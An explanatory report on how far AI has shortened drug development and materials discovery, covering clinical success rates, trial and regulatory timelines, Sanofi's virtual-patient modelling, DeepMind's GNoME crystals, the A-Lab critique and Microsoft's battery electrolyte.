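*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises another explanation for good Phase I results, from Bender and his co-authors. Most AI programmes use established biology and chemistry, where safety and absorption problems are less likely anyway. IQVIA's data fit this, since the largest share of its AI-enabled programmes designed molecules for known targets. But AI companies aren't beating their peers in Phase II, where a large advantage from known targets should also appear, because other researchers have often found some evidence that those targets matter. Perhaps the targets are familiar to chemists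 but unproven in patients.

Several well-known disappointments also involved doubts about whether the drug works. According to the review *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion Pharmaceuticals reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994, and Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that kind had little effect. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) adds a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI, which never got past an early trial. These cases came to public attention because they were failures, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

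More informative results are coming. Santoro (2026) notes that 2026 is the first year in which a meaningful number of AI-designed drugs reach Phase III. AIAIAI.FYI lists two Phase III trials of an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines optimised with AI. Their main results are due in late 2028 or early 2029, and rentosertib's should follow later in 2029.

### What an improvement is worth at each stage

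In August 2026, Bender, Scannell, Shaywitz and others published a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that modelled the effects of equal improvements in speed, cost and the chance of success across drug development. Shaywitz reports in Timmerman Report that improving clinical success, especially around Phase II, had the largest effect. He says much AI work focuses on finding the first molecules that bind to a target because data are plentiful there, which he compares to searching for lost keys under the streetlight.

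A model with invented costs shows why Phase II matters so much. Suppose each drug that enters trials costs $15 million in early work and $15 million in Phase I, while Phase II costs $40 million and Phase III $150 million. As in the earlier example, half of the drugs pass Phase I, a third of those pass Phase II and three-fifths of those pass Phase III. Since half of the drugs reach Phase II and a sixth reach Phase III, the average spending per drug is $75 million. One drug in ten succeeds, so each success costs $750 million.

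Now improve one thing at a time by a fifth:

| Stage | Cost per success if the stage is a fifth cheaper | Cost per success if a fifth fewer drugs fail there |
|---|---|---|
| Early work | $720 million | not modelled |
| Phase I | $720 million | $700 million |
| Phase II | $710 million | $607 million |
| Phase III | $700 million | $662 million |

Cutting Phase II failures saves the most because two-thirds of the drugs that enter Phase II fail there. Removing a fifth of those failures raises the Phase II pass rate from 33% to 47%, while removing a fifth of Phase I failures raises the Phase I pass rate only from 50% to 60%. Each Phase III failure wastes more money, but fewer drugs reach Phase III and a smaller share of them fail.

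Faster discovery mainly brings income forward. Cutting the 4.5 years of discovery by a fifth saves 0.9 years. If a company discounts future income at 10% a year, income that arrives 0.9 years earlier is worth about 9% more. An earlier launch can also mean more sales before the patent expires, which is probably the best financial argument for speed. If a drug normally sells under patent for ten years, an extra 0.9 years adds roughly another 9%. Together the two gains come to just under 20%, whereas cutting Phase II failures by a fifth raises the expected income from each drug that enters trials by 40%.

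These results depend on Phase II being the weakest step. For a company working only on well-proven targets, with a Phase II rate of perhaps 60%, removing a fifth of the failures would raise income by only 13%, and speed would be worth more.

### Halved discovery against a ten-point gain in Phase II

Most AI companies promise to cut the discovery stage by more than a fifth. A fairer test of their case is to compare halving that stage with raising the Phase II success rate from 33% to 43%.

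With the same round numbers, the overall chance of success starts at 10%, close to the 10.8% that the IQVIA Institute reported for the whole industry in 2023 and a little above the 7.9% in the review *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. By the attrition formula, the ten-point gain raises the overall chance to 13%, so a company needs 7.7 starts per successful drug instead of ten. Halving discovery time leaves the number of starts at ten but shortens the 13.5-year path to 11.25 years.

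The table shows how many drugs a new company would have launched, on average, after a given number of years if it started ten drugs in Phase I every year.

| Years since the company began | No improvement | Discovery takes half as long | Phase II success ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 21 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 16.5 | 18.8 | 21.5 |

Faster discovery gives the company a fixed lead of 2.25 drugs. A higher Phase II success rate adds 0.3 drugs every year, so it catches up after seven and a half years of launches and stays ahead from then on. Someone who mainly cares about the next twenty years could still reasonably choose faster discovery.

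The table assumes that the company can't run more trials. If it could pay for twice as many, a discovery stage that took half as long could supply the extra drugs, and the company would launch twice as many drugs each year but also pay for twice as many failures. In the cost model above, halving both the cost and the duration of early work lowers the cost per success to $675 million, and the ten-point gain in Phase II lowers it to about $635 million.

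How soon success rates rise depends on how AI improves them. If AI picks better targets, companies will see the benefit only after taking new projects through the whole development process. If it picks the patients most likely to respond, the rate could rise for drugs already about to enter Phase II. In that case, the gains from higher success rates could overtake those from faster discovery much sooner than the table suggests.

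The same arithmetic applies to the Phase I advantage that IQVIA found. If AI raises the Phase I success rate from 50% to 75% and later rates stay the same, the overall success rate rises from 10% to 15%, a larger increase than the ten-point gain in Phase II would produce. If AI raises the Phase I rate from 70% to 75%, a company gets only 7% more drugs from the same number entering Phase I. The larger gain would also send 50% more drugs into Phase II, where they would need patients and trial sites.

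### Whether an AI-discovered drug has won approval

The FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug when AIAIAI.FYI last checked its list on 18 November 2026. As of early December, the closest to approval is zasocitinib, though whether it counts as AI-discovered depends on the definition. Nimbus found it by assessing more than 13,000 compounds by computer. In its two main trials, about seven in ten patients on the drug had little or no psoriasis left after 16 weeks, against roughly one in eight on placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027.

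*Primer fármaco innovador de China desarrollado con ayuda de la IA* (2026) reports that China's drug regulator gave conditional approval to Mprosevir, a pill for mild to moderate Covid-19 in adults. Its developers, researchers at Westlake University in Hangzhou and an affiliated laboratory and company, describe it as AI-assisted. Pearlman's statement that no AI-designed drug had won approval by September 2026 is true only if Mprosevir doesn't count.

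AI helped find the drug, but its part was limited. The team started with a DNA-encoded library, a mixture of 49 billion compounds that each carry a DNA tag, so researchers can pull out those that stick to a protein and identify them from the tags. Screening it left more than 100 promising compounds. According to 刘 (2026), in *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*, an article from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, an AI model then chose nine of them to make and test, and six strongly blocked the target. One became the drug, after the team spent two more years trying to improve it and concluded that the original was the best.

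Choosing nine compounds out of 100 saved the chemists a lot of work. But the compounds came from the library, and the target, the enzyme that Pfizer's nirmatrelvir blocks, was one of the best known in medicine. More than 100 projects worldwide were aimed at it by the end of 2025. Mprosevir therefore counts as an AI drug under the loose definition that some trackers use, but not under one that requires AI to find the target or design the molecule. Huang Jing, one of the Westlake scientists, told the newspaper that AI has cut costs and improved efficiency but has not yet transformed drug development as a whole.

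The developers of Westlake University's AI-assisted drug say it took three and a half years from discovery to the end of its trials. *西湖大学自主研发，国内首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Tide News (潮新闻), contrasts this with the usual ten years. The comparison is unfair because the ten years run to approval. The Westlake team formed in March 2020 and chose its compound six months after starting work on the enzyme. If the three and a half years began that March, the trials ended in about September 2023, and approval came nearly three years later. The whole path would then have taken almost six and a half years, which is still faster than usual.

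Pfizer, which began work on the same enzyme in the same month, won US emergency authorisation for nirmatrelvir in December 2021, after 21 months. It started with more advantages and its regulator was moving quickly, so the comparison provides little evidence about AI. The two teams took similar times to find their molecules, four and six months. Most of the difference came afterwards, and the wait between the end of trials and approval made up nearly half of Mprosevir's total development time.

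## Whether trials, drug review and manufacturing can be made faster

In the years between a drug's first human dose and its approval, some steps last a fixed time, such as a trial that has to follow patients for 52 weeks. Others depend on capacity, such as the supply of patients, trial hospitals, toxicology laboratories and production lines. The remaining time is spent on organisation, such as signing contracts, deciding whether to continue, writing documents and waiting for a regulator.

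IQVIA's figures allow a rough division of the ten-year clinical path:

| Kind of time | What it includes | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Gaps between trials (20 months) and regulatory review (12 months) | 32 months |
| Capacity | Enrolling three trials at the median of 16.3 months each | 49 months |
| Mostly biology | Treating and following the last patients to join, and analysing the data | 39 months |

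The split is crude, because the medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the whole and Phase I trials usually enrol faster than the others. Opening a hospital for a trial also takes a lot of paperwork, so some of the time counted as capacity is spent on organisation. Still, biology seems to account for only about a third of the clinical path. Halving enrolment times and the gaps between trials would save nearly three years, compared with the year or so that drug companies seem to be saving in the laboratory.

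The part of a trial's length that is set by biology varies by disease, from 16 weeks in Takeda's psoriasis trials to three to five years in an osteoporosis trial. Some animal tests also have set lengths. For a drug that people will take for years, international guidelines call for about six months of dosing in rats and nine in dogs or monkeys. Companies can run these tests during the early human trials, so they delay a project only if they start late.

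### The Covid vaccines of 2020

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that people can shorten the slow stages, though AI contributed little to their speed. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020. Moderna designed its vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received it in mid-March. On 11 December the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech for emergency use, eleven months after the sequence was published, whereas earlier vaccines had commonly taken a decade.

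Much of the time saved on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine came from how the work was organised. The companies wrote a single protocol for all three phases, chose their final vaccine and dose in late July 2020, and started the large stage within days. By comparison, rentosertib, Insilico's lung drug, waited 25 months between Phase IIa and Phase III. Pfizer and BioNTech also sent data to the FDA as it became available, and the agency authorised the vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the formal application. Emergency authorisation requires less evidence than full approval, which followed in August 2021.

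Money and public enthusiasm overcame most of the capacity limits. The Pfizer trial enrolled more than 43,000 people in under four months because most adults were eligible and many wanted to join. Companies built up production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Pfizer used its own money, while the US government paid Moderna and others. Some of that spending produced no usable vaccine. Merck, for instance, dropped both of its vaccines in January 2021. Production still fell short, and Pfizer cut its 2020 target from 100 million doses to 50 million because it could not get enough raw materials in time.

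High infection rates during the pandemic shortened vaccine trials, whose length biology usually sets. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have caught the disease to compare the two groups. In the main analysis of the Pfizer trial, about 17,500 people on placebo had 162 cases over an average of about six weeks each, a rate of about 7% a year. At a tenth of that rate, the same group would have needed about 15 months to produce as many cases. A few years earlier, the Zika epidemic faded before developers could show that their vaccines protected anyone.

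Cases came in so fast that the wait for safety data determined when Pfizer could apply for authorization. The FDA wanted at least two months of follow-up after the second dose for half of the participants, and Pfizer applied soon after reaching that point.

Few drug projects could copy all of this. Regulators and hospitals gave Covid projects priority, and many other trials stopped in the spring of 2020. Giving one project priority adds no capacity, so it cannot speed up every project at once.

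Overlapping the phases is easier to copy, but it wastes money whenever the earlier phase fails. Suppose a company can save ten months by spending $30 million on preparing Phase III before the Phase II results arrive. If a third of drugs pass Phase II, the company spends $90 million for each one that passes, of which $60 million is wasted. If choosing better drugs raises the pass rate to half, the waste per success falls to $30 million. AI that improved success rates could therefore shorten development indirectly, by making it cheaper to start the next phase early.

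### What AI has changed in running trials

Finding patients takes up much of the time needed for clinical trials, and hospitals often miss eligible people because the relevant details are hard to find in doctors' notes. A randomised trial at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, published in *JAMA* in 2025, assigned 4,476 possible candidates for a heart failure trial to screening by staff alone or by staff using a language model. In the group screened with the model, 35 patients enrolled, compared with 19 in the group screened by staff alone.

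Randomisation makes this good evidence, but it comes from one hospital group, and few patients enrolled. The gain might also shrink if every trial used such software, because companies testing drugs for the same disease often compete for the same patients.

The evidence on choosing trial sites is weaker. McKinsey, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, says AI can speed up enrolment by 10% to 15% by picking hospitals that recruit well. If that held for every trial, it would save about two months per trial, or five to seven months over the whole path. Nobody has published a randomised comparison like the one done in Boston.

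Companies also use language models to write trial documents. Merck has said that its software cut the time to write a first draft of a clinical study report, which describes a trial and its results, from 180 hours to 80. If one person did all the drafting, this would save two and a half working weeks. The saving would help, particularly with the last report before an application, but it is about 3% of the 20 months that projects spend between trials. IQVIA's president blames those gaps on late decisions and poor preparation, which faster drafting would not fix.

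#### Simulated control patients

Simulated patients could make trials smaller. The company Unlearn trains a model on past trials to predict how each new participant would have fared on placebo. Researchers still randomise real people to the drug or the placebo, but they use the predictions to remove some of the variation between patients that has nothing to do with the drug. If the predictions have a correlation of *r* with the real outcomes, the trial needs roughly *r*² fewer patients:

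patients needed = (1 − *r*²) × patients needed without the predictions

With a correlation of 0.5, a trial that would need 320 people could enroll 240 instead. At 13 patients a month, the rate rentosertib's Phase III needs to stay on schedule, this would shorten enrollment by about six months.

Actual correlations tend to be lower. When Unlearn and the drug company AbbVie reanalysed an Alzheimer's trial, they found correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 and estimated that the trial could have been 9% to 15% smaller. This gain is modest, but a company can calculate it in advance from old trials, which it can't do for most of the gains that vendors promise. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted the statistical method for certain Phase II and III trials in 2022.

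Replacing the placebo group entirely with data from earlier patients would let trials recruit even fewer people, but it would carry much more risk. Without randomisation, a drug can look effective because the new patients were healthier than the earlier ones, or because ordinary care has improved since then.

### Sanofi's skipped study

Sanofi's asthma drug lunsekimig is the clearest case in which a computer model removed a step from a trial programme. Companies usually follow the first human doses with small studies of repeated dosing, then run a Phase IIb trial that compares several doses over a longer time. *In-silico clinical trials in virtual asthma patients powered by QSP*, a 2024 conference abstract from Sanofi by Siokis, Wagenhuber and colleagues, describes how the company went directly from a single-dose study to Phase IIb. ConsultantLive reports a single-dose study of 36 adults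 with mild-to-moderate asthma (*Lunsekimig meets end points in asthma and CRSwNP, misses in atopic dermatitis*).

Sanofi's scientists built a mathematical model of asthma from equations for how immune cells and signalling proteins affect one another. They fitted the model to laboratory data and to published Phase II trials of five other antibodies, then checked it against Phase III trials of four of those. Lunsekimig blocks two signalling proteins, TSLP and IL-13. One of the earlier antibodies blocks TSLP and another blocks IL-13, so the scientists had human data on blocking each protein, but not on blocking both together.

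Sanofi created 1,000 virtual patients by varying the model's settings. It then predicted the results of the single-dose study without using any of the study's data, and its *Digital "Twinning"* (2024) reports that the predictions matched well. Sanofi next simulated various dosing schedules and used the results to choose the Phase IIb doses. Wagenhuber (2024), in *Applications of Virtual Patients in Pharmaceutical Development*, notes that the FDA accepted the plan and that Sanofi had never done this before.

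The Phase IIb trial compared doses in patients, although Reuters reported, in the article republished by Ya Libnan, that Sanofi had skipped "a dose-selection study". Sanofi (2026) announced in April that the trial had met its main goals, reducing asthma attacks over 48 weeks and improving lung function. The drug missed its main goal in a separate trial in eczema, which the asthma model doesn't cover.

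Sanofi's estimate that it saved at least a year is plausible. Its Phase IIa trial of lunsekimig in people with nasal polyps measured the result after 24 weeks, and recruiting patients and preparing the next trial would have added months. Sanofi also took a risk, because if the model had been wrong about the doses, the company might have found out only at the end of a much longer trial.

The method is AI only in a loose sense, although Sanofi's 2024 article has the subtitle "Clinical Trials Powered by AI". Wagenhuber's slides describe ordinary differential equations, which drug modellers used for decades before today's AI and which depend on people writing down how the disease works. A company could have done much of this without machine learning, so the saved year is better evidence for disease modelling than for the kind of AI that designs molecules.

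The approach also needs a disease that scientists understand well. Sanofi says its virtual patients work best for illnesses caused by a single gene and are much less useful in cancer. Its other main example, Xenpozyme, treats such an illness, an inherited enzyme deficiency. The company used a model to argue that results in adults also applied to children, which helped it avoid extra trials in children.

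Lunsekimig still has years of development ahead. Veeva's *Study of lunsekimig (SAR443765) compared with placebo in adults* describes a trial that plans to enrol 1,147 people and treat them for up to 52 weeks. Duke University's *PERSEPHONE* lists a grant, running from February 2026 to September 2030, for the university's part in a later-stage trial, though a grant can outlast its trial. The grant began two months before Sanofi announced its Phase IIb results, so Sanofi, too, seems to have overlapped some steps.

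### How long regulators take

The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application, or six months for priority drugs. Acceptance takes up to two months. Most decisions arrive close to these deadlines. The median review time for novel drugs was 11.7 months in 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*, and Pink Sheet reports a similar figure for 2025. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) says the agency's drug centre met its goal date for 44 of the 46 novel drugs it approved in 2025.

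If the FDA normally decides near its deadline, AI that saves reviewers time may not speed up reviews much, because a reviewer who finishes early may just have more time for the next application. In 2025 the agency gave its staff a language-model assistant called Elsa, after a reviewer in an earlier pilot said that AI could do in minutes some tasks that used to take three days. Some employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies. Roland reports that the agency has also issued draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their submissions, which affects what they can send rather than how quickly the FDA reviews it.

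Avoiding a second round of review would save more time. Seven of the 46 novel drugs approved in 2025 needed more than one round. The FDA usually allows six months to review a substantial resubmission, and the company first needs time to fix the problem. Averaged over all 46 drugs, the extra rounds added at least a month per drug.

#### The voucher experiment

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much faster review route, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* gives a target of one to two months for a decision and says that the usual approval standards apply. Companies send material early, senior officials discuss each drug with the review team, and the FDA contacts the company more often.

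FDA's *FAQs Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* describes a pre-submission period of about 60 days and then a short check that the application is complete, neither of which is included in the target review time. The whole process should therefore take roughly three to four months, compared with about twelve for a standard review.

*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers had won approval by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. Eight months is about 5% of a 13.5-year development path, a little less than the saving from faster discovery. The FDA saved this time by reorganising its own work.

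Reuters also reported that the FDA had shelved the programme, which the US health department denies. The agency has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. The consumer group CSPI (2026) found that companies that have drug-pricing deals with the White House sell 10 of the 22 drugs, so the FDA may not have awarded vouchers on medical urgency alone. The first approval was for the relaunch of an old antibiotic, Augmentin XR, which was presumably easier to review than a new molecule.

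If the programme grew, it would need more reviewers. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the agency is still rebuilding after large staff losses in 2025 and that drug developers find it harder to deal with. Reviewing some applications faster without more staff would make the others wait longer.

#### Japan, Europe and China

The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a London research group, compares six regulators every year. The figures below are its medians. The approval times for 2024 come from RAPS's *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times*, and the rest come from Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026). The last column shows how long companies waited to apply to each regulator after applying to their first.

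| Regulator | Approval time, 2024 | Approval time, 2025 | Delay before applying, 2025 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 290 days | – | 807 days |
| United States | 356 days | – | usually none |
| Canada | 363 days | – | 670 days |
| Australia | 369 days | – | 700 days |
| European Union | 430 days | 448 days | 69 days |
| Switzerland | 444 days | 413 days | 569 days |

Japan's regulator is the fastest of the six, but patients in Japan may get a drug about three years after the first application for approval anywhere, because companies apply there so late. A faster review would barely shorten this wait. Japan has tried to reduce the delay in applications by dropping, in most cases, its requirement for a separate Phase I trial in Japanese volunteers before the country joins an international trial. Its regulator has also appointed a chief AI officer and published a plan for using AI in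 its work, according to Roland.

In Europe, EMA scientists have 210 days of working time to assess a drug. The rest of the 448 days is mostly spent on companies answering questions, while the clock is stopped, and on the European Commission's final decision. Helping companies draft answers faster is one of the more promising uses of AI here. In Switzerland, settling the wording of a drug's label took 119 days in 2025, even after the regulator cut that stage by 22 days.

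The official wait before a trial can start is longer in China than in the United States. The FDA has 30 calendar days to object to a first human trial, while China's regulator normally has 60 working days and since 2025 has offered a 30-working-day route for some innovative drugs. Chinese companies save time because hospitals can run early studies of some treatments, particularly cell and gene therapies, after their own ethics review. Large hospitals also recruit quickly, as Insilico found with rentosertib.

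### Manufacturing

A drug cannot come into use until a factory can make enough of it, and part of preparing to manufacture it takes a fixed time. A company applying to sell a new chemical drug normally needs a year of data showing that three batches stay stable in storage. Tests at higher temperatures give an earlier indication, but regulators still want the real-time results. Careful companies run the storage tests during Phase III, so the tests cause delay mainly when a company changes its manufacturing process late.

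Production problems can hold up drugs that already work. The FDA approved the weight-loss drug Wegovy in June 2021, but supplies ran short from 2022 until early 2025. Its maker, Novo Nordisk, expanded partly by buying existing plants, including one in Bloomington, Indiana, that fills vials and syringes for several companies. In 2025, the FDA turned down Scholar Rock's drug for spinal muscular atrophy because of inspectors' findings at that plant, a rejection that better design or testing of the drug would not have prevented.

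AI may help engineers find good production conditions with fewer experiments, which would shorten the work before large-scale production. But little public data shows how much time this saves. A new plant for injected drugs commonly takes several years to build and qualify. Formation Bio lists manufacturing among the steps that companies can speed up but cannot shrink from years to weeks.

### New rules and the need for proof

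Teslo's argument that rules limit the speed of medicine is strongest where the rules only add waiting. Japan's change on Phase I trials and the FDA's vouchers saved time without lowering the standard of proof. The FDA also said in 2025 that it would phase out many animal tests for antibody drugs, partly in favour of computer models. That could cut months of work, but if a model missed a harmful effect, the effect would first appear in human volunteers.

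Changing what a trial has to prove is harder. Under its accelerated approval programme, the FDA can approve a drug on an early sign of benefit and ask for proof later. In 2011 it approved Makena, a hormone injection to prevent premature birth, partly because fewer women given the drug in a trial gave birth before 37 weeks. A larger trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Patients got Makena years sooner than they would have under stricter rules, and it probably didn't help them. Accelerated approval has also brought effective cancer drugs to patients early, so the case for it depends on how well the early sign predicts the real benefit in each disease.

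Amodei hopes AI will predict benefit well enough for smaller and shorter trials to be safe. Formation Bio points out that regulators would first need to see such predictions come true repeatedly. About 30% of drugs pass Phase II, so a company whose model picked ten drugs would need at least six to pass for luck to be an unlikely explanation. With 20 drugs, it would need at least ten. Phase II trials can take two to four years, and success in cancer would be weak evidence that the model works for Alzheimer's disease. A company could test all ten drugs at once and have the results by about 2030, but it would need the money, patients and trial sites for ten trials.

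## Materials: from computer screening to products

A new magnet or battery material needs no human trials or approval from a drug regulator, so AI might have more room to shorten its development than a drug's. But materials have been about as slow to reach the market as drugs. When the US government launched its Materials Genome Initiative in 2011, it estimated that materials usually took 10 to 20 years to go from first research to first use, and it aimed to halve that time. Much of the AI work since then has gone into the first step, finding crystals that should be able to exist.

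### How a computer predicts that a crystal is stable

Screening programs usually start from known crystals and swap some of their elements for others. This produces millions of candidates, most of which could never exist because their atoms would rearrange into other compounds.

Atoms tend to settle into the arrangement with the lowest energy, so the software compares each candidate's energy with that of other compounds the same atoms could form. For example, the atoms in a candidate made of lithium, yttrium and chlorine could instead form a mixture of lithium chloride and yttrium chloride. If the mixture has an energy of −2.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom and the candidate has −2.02, the candidate is stable by 20 thousandths of an eV, or 20 meV. If the candidate has −1.97, it should tend to fall apart. Chemists say it lies 30 meV above the hull, the lowest energy that any combination of known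 compounds can reach with the same ingredients.

The standard way to calculate these energies is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate solution of the quantum mechanics of electrons. It is accurate enough to be useful but too slow for millions of crystals. A machine-learning model trained on finished DFT calculations can estimate the energies much faster. In Microsoft's *Discoveries in weeks, not years*, Nathan Baker, who works on the company's chemistry software, says the speedup can be as much as half a million times. Aykol (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes a pipeline that generates candidate crystals, filters them with such a model and checks the remaining candidates with DFT. Graphcore Research's *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* explains that DeepMind also added the DFT results to the model's training data, so its estimates improved with each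 round.

Even a correct prediction of stability leaves out most of what a manufacturer needs to know. The calculation assumes a perfect crystal at absolute zero. It does not show which powders to mix or how hot to heat them, and some stable compounds form too slowly to be practical. Stability isn't strictly necessary either. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it does not turn into graphite in everyday use.

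### DeepMind's 2.2 million crystals

*Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, November 2023) reported that DeepMind's screening system, GNoME, had found 2.2 million crystals with lower energies than any combination of previously known compounds. After DeepMind compared the new crystals with one another, 380,000 remained, because many were less stable than others in the same batch.

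In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, checked by hand ten crystals drawn at random from the stable list. All ten had the structure of a compound already in the standard database, usually with different elements. They also counted 41,667 entries, 11% of the list, that contain strongly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, so a new actinium compound is unlikely to end up in a product.

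Their most serious objection concerns how the atoms are arranged. One predicted crystal contains terbium and samarium, whose atoms are so alike that in a real crystal they would be scattered at random over the same positions. DFT at absolute zero ignores entropy, which favours disorder at the temperatures chemists use, so it gives each metal its own fixed position. The result looks like a new crystal, but a chemist would call it a known structure containing a mixture of metals. This probably happened often, since about a third of DeepMind's stable crystals belong to four types that lack a centre of symmetry, and such types are uncommon among crystals that people have made.

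DeepMind told 404 Media, for its article *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, that it stood by all its claims. It said that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals, and that putting new elements into known structures was part of the design. Cheetham and Seshadri accept that the method gives believable compositions, but they object that a chemist looking for a material to do a particular job would not search through a list of two million.

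Hundreds of successful syntheses are good evidence that many of the predicted compounds are real, but little evidence that they are useful. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a forum essay, says its writer knows of no new material that has come out of GNoME. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, told 404 Media that scientists know the properties of only a fraction of the 50,000 or so inorganic crystals already on record, so predicting properties might be more useful than predicting more crystals.

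### The A-Lab and its critics

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to make predicted compounds. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. One model, trained on published recipes, draws on similar compounds to propose up to five ways to make the target, and a second model suggests a temperature. Robotic arms mix the powders, heat them, grind the product and measure its X-ray scattering pattern, which depends on its crystal structure. If the target makes up less than half of the product, another program works out which reactions went wrong and suggests new ingredients.

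According to Chemistry World, the team first reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, at about 21 experiments a day. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, questioned the X-ray analysis almost immediately and then worked with Schoop on a full review. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 claimed products, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. They thought that about two-thirds were known compounds with disordered atoms, the same problem that Cheetham and Seshadri found in GNoME. In other samples, a mixture of known compounds explained the X-ray pattern better than the target did.

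Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, conceded that a human could analyse the samples better than the software had, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Later, in an *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. After reanalysing the samples by hand, they confirmed 36 of the products, called four inconclusive and removed one whose formula had mistakenly been included in the training data.

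The corrected count is 36 successes out of 57 targets. Leeman and colleagues would still reject many of these, partly because Szymanski and colleagues count a run as a success if it makes a partly disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues would often call that version a known material. The robots may therefore have made much of what the team asked for without discovering a new material.

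The failures are more useful for judging how much time AI could save. Only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target. Of the 17 targets the robots failed to make, 11 failed because a reaction was too slow, and three probably failed because the calculations were wrong. Researchers made two of the 17 by regrinding samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. Among the compounds tested, predicted stability was not clearly related to whether the robots could make them.

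Each sample spent four hours at its full temperature, as it might have in an ordinary laboratory. The A-Lab gained speed by heating several samples at once and working around the clock, so the gain is mostly in throughput. Even at that pace, trying all 380,000 of GNoME's stable crystals would take about 310 years, so a shorter list of promising materials would be more useful than a longer list of stable ones.

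### From 32 million candidates to one battery

Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, set out to find a solid electrolyte for batteries. An electrolyte lets charged atoms (ions) pass between the two ends of a battery. Most lithium batteries use a liquid one, which can leak or catch fire.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*, describe the screening. They generated 32.6 million candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, and a machine-learning model predicted that 589,609 of these were stable. Further filters kept materials that block electrons, resist chemical breakdown and let lithium move easily, then removed those that were heavy, stiff or made from expensive elements. This left 23 candidates, 18 of them with new compositions.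 The whole search took less than 80 hours on about 1,000 rented cloud computers.

The filters rejected most of the solid electrolytes already known to work, including two of the best studied. The stability model's average error was about 30 meV per atom, and the four materials the team chose to make lay between 15 and 39 meV above the hull. The team checked the finalists with more accurate calculations, but errors of that size will cause the filter to discard some good materials before that check.

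To make the four materials, PNNL's chemists ground the ingredients by hand with a mortar and pestle, pressed them into pellets and baked them for five hours. Three of the four attempts gave the same well-known compound, Li₃YCl₆. The fourth gave Na₂LiYCl₆, a crystal in which sodium replaced two of every three lithium atoms. Its X-ray pattern matched the prediction, though the sample still contained a little unreacted lithium chloride.

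Microsoft's *Unlocking a new era for scientific discovery with AI* announced the material in January 2024 and said it had gone from raw ingredients to a working prototype. The published timings are approximate. In Science News Explores' *Artificial intelligence helped design a new type of battery*, Vijay Murugesan of PNNL said that about six months passed between the first attempt to make the material and a working battery, which he called "superfast". Chemistry World gives less than nine months for discovery and synthesis together. The 80 hours of computing were therefore about 1% of the nine months, and eliminating them would have delivered the battery only about three days earlier.

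A fair comparison would be with what chemists would have tried without the computer search. They would not have sorted the list by older methods, which Baker says would have taken decades. Chemists usually vary materials they already know, and Na₂LiYCl₆ is a blend of two compounds that were in the literature by the early 1990s. But Yan Zeng, a materials scientist who did not work on the project, told Science News Explores that people would not normally mix lithium and sodium in an electrolyte. The computer search may have saved little time but suggested a material that chemists would have skipped.

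#### What became of it

The new material conducts ions poorly. Chen and colleagues had calculated a conductivity of 0.12 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm) at room temperature. They measured 0.0022 mS/cm at 100 °C, where ions move much more easily. Extrapolating to room temperature with their own figure for how conductivity changes with temperature gives about 0.00003 mS/cm, roughly 4,000 times below the prediction.

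Other laboratories have reached far higher conductivity with other compositions. *Li2TaS1−xOxCl5* (Ogbolu, Gamaralalage and colleagues, 2025) reported about 4.2 mS/cm at room temperature from a lithium electrolyte that took two hours to make. *4 V Na Solid State Batteries* (Zhou, Bazak and colleagues, 2024) reported 1.2 mS/cm from a sodium one. Chen and colleagues' material conducts better with more lithium, but adding lithium undermines its main selling point, which was using up to 70% less of it. There may also be a limit to how much lithium this kind of crystal can hold. *Structure and ion conducting properties of mixed-alkali Na3–xLixInCl6 solid electrolytes* (Le Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that lithium could replace only a fifth of the sodium in a close relative with indium in place of yttrium.

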